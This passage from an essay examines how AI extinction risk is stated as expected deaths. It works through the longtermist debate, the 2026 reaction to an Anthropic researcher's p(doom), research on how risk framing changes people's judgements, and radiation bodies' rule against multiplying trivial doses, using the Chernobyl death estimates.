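Thorstad's critics answer that they don't need to show lasting safety is likely. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk to nearly zero and, if it could, a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills everyone first. The chance of lasting safety is then 1 per cent, which divides the value of preventing extinction by only 100. Bostrom's trillion lives per basis point becomes 10 billion, still about 12,000 times the figure for people alive today.

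A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* criticised Thorstad for neglecting uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent a century, but gives a 1 per cent chance that it will stay at one in a million. Reducing the risk by one basis point is then worth about a billion lives on average, and nearly all of that value comes from the model they consider unlikely.

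Thorstad replies that "assignments of probability are not arguments". Nobody has derived the 1 per cent from anything, and increasingly powerful technology might make later centuries more dangerous. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog added that the argument has changed. It began with the claim that dangerous technology threatens a vast future, but now also requires that the same technology, used well, can remove nearly all other dangers, a claim that people who don't believe in superintelligence will reject.

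Ord suggested that even a 1 in a million chance of very low risk would be enough for Bostrom's argument. He cited the nautilus, a relative of the squid whose family has survived for 500 million years. The nautilus is a weak precedent, since it never invented anything that could wipe it out, and people mention it because it survived. A 1 in a million chance is also too small to support Bostrom's number. Multiplying it by 10¹⁶ gives 10 billion expected future lives, so cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 lives instead of Bostrom's 100 million.

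Yet 10 billion is slightly more than the number of people alive. For anyone who accepts Bostrom's values and his 10¹⁶, future people therefore count for less than present ones in the sum only if the chance of lasting safety is below about one in a million. Putting the chance that low is a very confident claim about the distant future, and it needs an argument as much as the 1 per cent does. A critic could instead doubt that anyone should act on such remote chances. Ord himself thought this might be a better criticism, because estimates like Bostrom's get much of their value from the least likely futures.

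### Returning to the people alive now

Multiplying by the present population gives 820,000 expected deaths per basis point of extinction risk, whether or not later centuries are safe and whether or not it is good to create happy people, so both sides can use the figure. Thorstad says his arguments do little against work that is justified by its benefits to people alive today. Ord says that if the risk stays high, the value of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "just large", close to its value when only the present population is counted.

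Counting only people alive today gives a smaller number of expected deaths, but it isn't always the cautious choice. When reducing the risk would also lead to deaths among people alive today, as in Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, leaving out later generations can reverse the decision.

It also leaves out what many people find worst about extinction. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would end human history. Kent asked almost the same question and didn't think the public had debated it enough for anyone to know the majority view.

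The two wars look almost equally bad if we count only present deaths. A one-basis-point (0.01 per cent) risk of the war that kills 99 per cent of people comes to about 812,000 expected deaths, and the same risk of the war that kills everyone comes to about 820,000. Someone who agrees with Parfit thinks most of what is at stake lies in the difference between the two wars, which this count puts at only about 8,000 expected deaths.

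## How people read these numbers

In September 2026 millions of people came across a p(doom) for the first time. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. That comes to more than 820 million expected deaths, though Hubinger didn't do the multiplication. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports that he also wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve themselves.

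### A warning, a sales pitch or a guess

Some prominent researchers took the number seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). But a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026).

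Coxon's post drew far more attention than similar warnings had. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that it had more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for one from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had prepared the audience, and that an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, may account for the rest of the attention. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence either way about the 10 per cent.

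Axios suggested that inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The outsiders have a point, because a probability already includes the speaker's uncertainty. If 10 per cent is Hubinger's honest estimate, his being unsure is no reason to treat it as lower.

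Newport went further and accused Anthropic in a headline of threatening to kill billions of people. The headline included the disaster's death toll but omitted its probability. Hubinger had not predicted billions of deaths or said he intended any.

Other people took the post for marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, explains how talk of extinction might benefit an AI company. Customers may assume that a product capable of killing everyone can also replace their staff. Frightened politicians may pass rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, and give less attention to privacy violations and other harms AI already causes.

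Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* quotes Coxon's written statement that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger still worked there, so that defence doesn't cover him. A financial motive is a reason to discount Hubinger's testimony, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. LaBossiere suspects that the claim is a rhetorical move, but still concludes that other people should stop the developers if they sincerely believe it and nobody knows they are wrong.

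The third complaint was false precision. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of flights, but there are no past AI-caused extinctions to base an estimate on. In a 2022 exercise with 169 forecasters and experts, estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from zero to about 75 per cent in nearly every group. The highest group median was 4.75 per cent, or 390 million expected deaths. Shendruk thinks combining the estimates only produces another baseless number.

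She also misstates the estimate she is criticising, giving Hubinger's deadline as 2030 when his decade runs to 2036. His "more than 10 per cent" is a round number with no upper limit, so it doesn't imply much precision. A better target is *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), because Robins's estimate a year earlier was 3.38 per cent. The final 2 in 17.42 represents two basis points, or 1.6 million expected deaths, while the revision was 1,404 basis points, or 1.15 billion expected deaths. Robins may have had good reasons to change his mind, but a second decimal place is unnecessary in an estimate that can change that much in a year.

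Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what people are multiplying. Risk analysts sometimes define risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, and Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard. For example, if an AI system helps somebody design a deadly virus, it is the virus that kills people, and vulnerability depends on vaccines and public health. Somebody might have designed the same virus a few years later without AI, in which case the AI system's marginal effect is to make the danger arrive sooner.

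It is also unclear whether a p(doom) allows for how people would react to the danger. A reader of AI Snake Oil, a newsletter sceptical of such forecasts, pointed out that an estimate of asteroid risk falls once it includes human behaviour, because people who saw an asteroid coming would try to deflect it. Hubinger doesn't say in his post whether he assumed that governments would respond to warnings like his. A RAND scientist described another approach in Scientific American. The scientist and two colleagues doubted that extinction probabilities were much use to policymakers, so they examined how an AI system could kill everyone if it tried.

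### 1,286 deaths in 10,000

The September argument was about a percentage, but Hubinger could have written "820 million deaths" instead. Psychologists have studied the effects of such rewording for decades, mostly with examples about diseases and medical treatments.

*How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) describes an experiment that Kimihiko Yamagishi published in 1997. He asked each person to rate the risk of well-known causes of death, using death rates per 100 people and per 10,000. People gave higher ratings to the figures per 10,000, whatever the underlying rate. Cancer seemed riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. Psychologists call this the ratio bias. People attend to the number of deaths and don't adjust enough for the size of the group.

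Bonner and Newell tested whether people neglect the time period in the same way. They asked 48 students in Sydney to rate eleven causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25, once with deaths per day and once, about a week later, with deaths per year. Cancer, for example, killed 100 Australians a day, or 36,500 a year. The average rating was 13.23 with the daily figures and 14.53 with the yearly ones, and ratings were higher with the yearly figures for all eleven causes.

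If the ratio bias applies to extinction, "820,000 deaths" should alarm people more than "0.01 per cent". The difference may not be huge, since a number 365 times as large moved the Sydney students' average by only 1.3 points. Eighteen of the 48 students found the smaller, daily figures more worrying.

The effect can be larger when people have to choose. Bonner and Newell cite a study in which José Luis Pinto-Prades and colleagues asked how high a risk of death people would accept from a medical treatment. Those who saw the risk as deaths per 100 patients accepted a risk of up to 37.1 per cent, but those who saw it as deaths per 1,000 accepted up to 17.6 per cent.

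All of these experiments gave the size of the group in some form, which "820,000 deaths" leaves out. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* criticises a British health service page for giving the benefit of breast screening only as about 1,300 lives saved a year. A minister comparing screening programmes may find that total useful, but a woman deciding whether to attend can't tell from it how likely screening is to help her. Similarly, a reader given only "820,000 deaths" may not work out that it means a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying for each person alive.

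### "1 in 10,000" may sound worse still

In 2011 Stefania Pighin and colleagues reported that people found a risk of "1 in 12" more likely and more worrying than "10 in 120". If this "1-in-X" effect extends to extinction risk, "1 in 10,000" should sound worse than "820,000 in 8.2 billion", which is the opposite of what the ratio bias predicts.

The effect held up in later studies but was smaller. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, repeated the experiment five times, and three of the results were not statistically significant. When they pooled their data with the original studies (11 comparisons, 1,131 people), they found a clear but modest effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Sirota and Juanchich (2019), in *Ratio Format Shapes Health Decisions*, concluded that the wording changes what people decide as well as how they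 feel.

Pighin (2023) offers a partial explanation of the conflict. In experiments on the 1-in-X effect, each person usually sees one format, while in experiments on the ratio bias, people usually choose between two. Someone who sees only "1 in 12" may picture the one unlucky person, while someone who sees both fractions can compare the numerators. That would suggest that "1 in 10,000" is more frightening than "820,000 in 8.2 billion" in a headline, but less frightening in a side-by-side table. This doesn't explain why Bonner and Newell's students, who rated their two formats a week apart, still showed the ratio bias.

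*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people perceived the same risk as lowest when it was written as a percentage. Compared with that format, perceived risk was 11 percentage points higher when the risk was written as "x in 100", 13 points higher as "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher as "1 in x". The smallest risk tested was 0.1 per cent, which is ten times a basis point, and the extra increase from using "1 in x" seemed to be shrinking at that end of the range.

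Very small risks are also hard to study with ordinary questionnaires. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people thought side effects were more likely in three of four imaginary cases when they read frequencies instead of percentages. One of the risks was 0.01 per cent, or one basis point. But the answer scale went up in steps of one percentage point, so nobody could record a belief between zero and 1 per cent, which is a hundred times the true risk.

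### Deaths for certain or a gamble

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes described by the number of people saved, and another chose between the same programmes described by the number who would die.

| Description | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
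| Lives saved | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

The result replicates well. In 2014 a project called Many Labs repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same effect at about half the original size. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. David Mandel argued that many people read "200 people are saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than the gamble. The effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin later removed the ambiguity in other ways and still found the effect.

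Suppose the choice is between releasing an AI system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone and a delay that will certainly cause 340,000 deaths. By analogy with the disease problem, describing both options in terms of deaths should make people more likely to choose the gamble of release, even though its expected death toll is higher.

That analogy is weak, because the disease problem used a two-thirds chance of disaster. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky had offered people a choice between a certain loss of 5 Israeli pounds and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, and 83 per cent took the certain loss. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which helps to explain why they buy insurance. On this evidence they would choose the delay. One in 1,000 is far closer to a basis point than two in three is, so this experiment is probably the better guide, if choices about money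 carry over to human lives.

The expected-death wording could also hide the gamble. A reader who sees "820,000 deaths" beside "340,000 deaths" may take both as certain and pick the smaller number. This would minimise expected deaths, but the reader would not have noticed that one of the options will probably kill nobody.

### Why 82 million may feel like 820,000

People's reactions to a death toll grow much more slowly than the toll itself, though a larger toll ought to matter roughly in proportion to its size. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

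Critics answered that the survey had also told people what share of the bird population was at stake, which was below 1 per cent for the two smaller numbers and only about 2 per cent for the largest. Later reviews found that in most surveys people do offer more for larger benefits, though seldom in proportion. Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson found the same pattern for human lives in a study of drinking water, where a 600-fold larger cut in the risk of death raised the average offer about fourfold, from 3.78 to 15.23 dollars.

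Economists who use the value of a statistical life expect people to pay ten times as much for a cut in risk that is ten times as large, as long as both cuts are small. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed the surveys in 1999 and found that few showed anything close to this, which is a problem for the measure. But when Hammitt, Graham and Phaedra Corso showed people the risk as dots in a large field, the amounts people offered were much closer to proportional.

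The psychologist Paul Slovic calls the general pattern psychic numbing. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people rated a plan to send clean water to Rwandan refugees. The plan would save 4,500 lives in every version, but they rated it more highly when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. In another experiment, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate their support for airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Support averaged 10.4 for equipment that would save 150 lives and 13.6 for equipment that would save 98 per cent of 150 lives. The second option saves fewer people, but 98 per cent is obviously a high proportion, while few people have a sense of whether 150 lives is a lot.

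Numbing predicts that readers will barely distinguish 820,000 expected deaths from 82 million, so stating a risk in deaths may make it harder to see the difference between a basis point and a percentage point. Gowers's figure of eight million lives might affect readers just as much if it were 800,000. The ratio bias predicts that bigger numbers alarm people more. Both predictions can be true if alarm rises with the number but levels off, which is roughly what happened with the Sydney students.

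The two lines of research conflict more seriously over the denominator. The refugee results suggest that readers will be less moved by "820,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people" than by "820,000 people", because a ten-thousandth of humanity seems small. The ratio bias implies that readers will mostly ignore the 8.2 billion. An advocate therefore can't tell from this research whether adding the denominator will lower alarm a little or a great deal.

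Slovic's best-known finding has not held up well. In 2007 he, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein reported that people gave an average of 2.38 dollars to help a named African girl but only 1.14 dollars when they read statistics about millions of hungry people. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues published a replication with about 1,000 participants and found no such effect. We therefore cannot confidently predict that a story about one victim of a future AI would raise more money than a count of 820,000 victims.

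### Giving the range as well as the number

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty about a number lowers readers' trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website, using facts such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Giving a numerical range beside the number reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the number was uncertain reduced it more.

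If an estimated risk of one basis point could be a hundred times too high or ten times too low, the range would run from 8,200 to 8.2 million expected deaths. Van der Bles and colleagues did not test a range that wide. Readers might trust the writer and still decide, correctly for many purposes, that the number is useless.

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found in 2014 that people took precise numbers as a sign of confidence and preferred advice from those who gave them. This suggests that a guess would seem better founded when stated as "820,000" expected deaths, with no range, than as a chance of "about one in ten thousand".

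*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because the shorter sentence doesn't say which people the 10% refers to or over what period. A writer on extinction can give a period, as Hubinger did, but can't name a group. For Hubinger's estimate, the group would have to be a set of comparable planets, one in ten of which will lose its inhabitants.

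There is less evidence on messages about AI. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation and other present harms. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, at least after a single reading. LaBossiere also has politicians' attention in mind, and that may work differently.

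None of these experiments tested the expected-death wording. Hoes and Gilardi did not compare different numbers for the same risk, and the older studies used risks that kill some people and spare others. In a simple direct test, researchers could give separate groups "0.01 per cent", "1 in 10,000", "820,000 expected deaths" and "a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 8.2 billion people die", then ask each reader how many deaths are likely. If many in the third group answered "about 820,000", the wording would be creating a false belief, regardless of how much it alarmed them.

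### The radiation rule against multiplying small doses

Radiation scientists have a similar dispute and a rule for it. High doses of radiation clearly cause cancer. For low doses, regulators generally assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, so no dose is perfectly safe. On this "linear no-threshold" model, one sievert, a large dose, adds about a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer, and a thousandth of a sievert adds about 0.005 per cent.

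Suppose an accident gives everyone on Earth 10 microsieverts, about as much as a person gets from natural sources in a day and a half. The sum is

8.2 billion people × 0.00001 sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 4,100 deaths.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most national regulators follow, said in its 2007 recommendations that calculating cancer deaths "from trivial individual doses should be avoided". The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) similarly said in 2012 that it does not recommend multiplying very low doses by large numbers of people to estimate health effects when the extra dose is no higher than natural background radiation.

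Their reason is that nobody has measured the 0.05 at such doses. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and below about 100 millisieverts a few extra cancers are hard to distinguish from the many that would have occurred anyway. The straight line may be too high at low doses, too low, or roughly right. Across billions of people, a small uncertainty about the line becomes an uncertainty of thousands of deaths.

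The ICRP allows engineers to multiply the average dose by the number of people exposed when they compare ways of protecting a workforce. A design that exposes workers to half the total dose of another is probably safer, even if nobody knows how many cancers either would cause.

### Chernobyl's 30 deaths, or 60,000

Estimates of deaths from the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine show how much an expected-death total depends on which people are included. Two workers died in the explosion, and 28 more people died of acute radiation sickness within months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 most heavily exposed people. The World Health Organization then added up to 5,000 among about 5 million people in less contaminated areas nearby.

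Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) extended the calculation to Europe up to 2065. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner extended it to the world in a report the same year for Green members of the European Parliament.

| Source | People covered | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 1986 | Plant workers and firefighters | 30 |
| Chernobyl Forum | The 600,000 most exposed | Up to 4,000 |
| WHO | Those and 5 million others nearby | Up to 9,000 |
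| Cardis and colleagues | Europe | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) |
| Fairlie and Sumner | The world | 30,000 to 60,000 |

The projections differ mainly because the higher ones include more people with smaller doses. UNSCEAR put the average extra dose over 20 years for some 500 million people in the rest of Europe at about 0.3 millisieverts, which is less than two months of natural radiation. At 5 per cent per sievert, that comes to 7,500 deaths. Doctors could never distinguish these from the tens of millions of other cancer deaths in Europe. UNSCEAR has declined to publish a total for people with low doses, citing "unacceptable uncertainties".

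In 2009 Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues claimed a far higher figure, 985,000 deaths by 2004. They attributed much of the rise in death rates in contaminated regions to radiation, rather than multiplying doses by a risk per unit of dose. Reviewers objected that the collapse of the Soviet Union had also raised death rates.

### Deaths the rule can hide

If the straight line is correct, the 7,500 deaths are real. They are statistical deaths, like those from air pollution, and leaving them out of the total does not prevent them. A reader who sees only "up to 4,000" could reasonably think that figure covers all the deaths.

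The rule could also reward a polluter for spreading the harm over more people. Suppose a plant gives a million people a dose of 1 millisievert each, for an expected 50 deaths. A taller chimney spreads the same material over 100 million people at 0.01 millisieverts each. The linear model still gives 50 expected deaths, but each dose is trivial, so under the ICRP's advice nobody should publish that figure.

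Newer evidence strengthens this objection. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that death rates from solid cancers rose with dose, and the rise was still visible among workers whose total dose was below 100 milligrays (about 100 millisieverts for this kind of radiation). That level is still hundreds of times the average European dose from Chernobyl, so the study doesn't settle what happens at doses that small, but it makes it harder to assume that low doses are harmless. The ICRP doesn't assume they are, and regulators still use the straight line to set limits. The bodies accept precautions but object to announcing a death toll.

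### One disaster instead of many small doses

On the linear model, a dose of 2 millisieverts gives a person a 1 in 10,000 risk of fatal cancer, because 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001. One basis point of extinction risk is therefore as dangerous to each person as most of a year's natural radiation. One microdoom corresponds to 20 microsieverts, or about three days of natural radiation. Both doses are within the range UNSCEAR's advice covers.

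The radiation bodies' warning applies to AI risk in one respect, because multiplying an unmeasured basis point by 8.2 billion multiplies any error in it too. The evidence on AI is also worse. Radiation scientists can observe the risk at high doses and argue about how to extrapolate to low doses, while nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI.

But better data would remove the ICRP's objection without making 820,000 a forecast. If scientists proved that the straight line holds at 0.3 millisieverts, the 7,500 Europeans would become a sound prediction, give or take a few hundred. Even if someone proved that a decision carried exactly a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction, the toll would be either nobody or everybody, not roughly 820,000 people.

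Applying the rule literally to extinction would understate the risk. After Chernobyl, a report could leave out the distant, lightly exposed population and still describe the harm to firefighters and nearby residents. With extinction, everyone runs the same small risk, so leaving out small individual risks would leave nothing to report. A regulator following the rule would treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8.2 billion people as zero.

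The ICRP permits using such numbers to compare options, and this use transfers better to AI when both options depend on the same uncertain number. If two release plans for an AI system differ only in that the first exposes the world to the danger for half as long, the first has roughly half the risk, however wrong the estimate for either may be. Comparing an AI project with an asteroid defence is harder, because the AI probability comes from somebody's judgement and the asteroid probability comes from counts of craters and objects in orbit, so there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.
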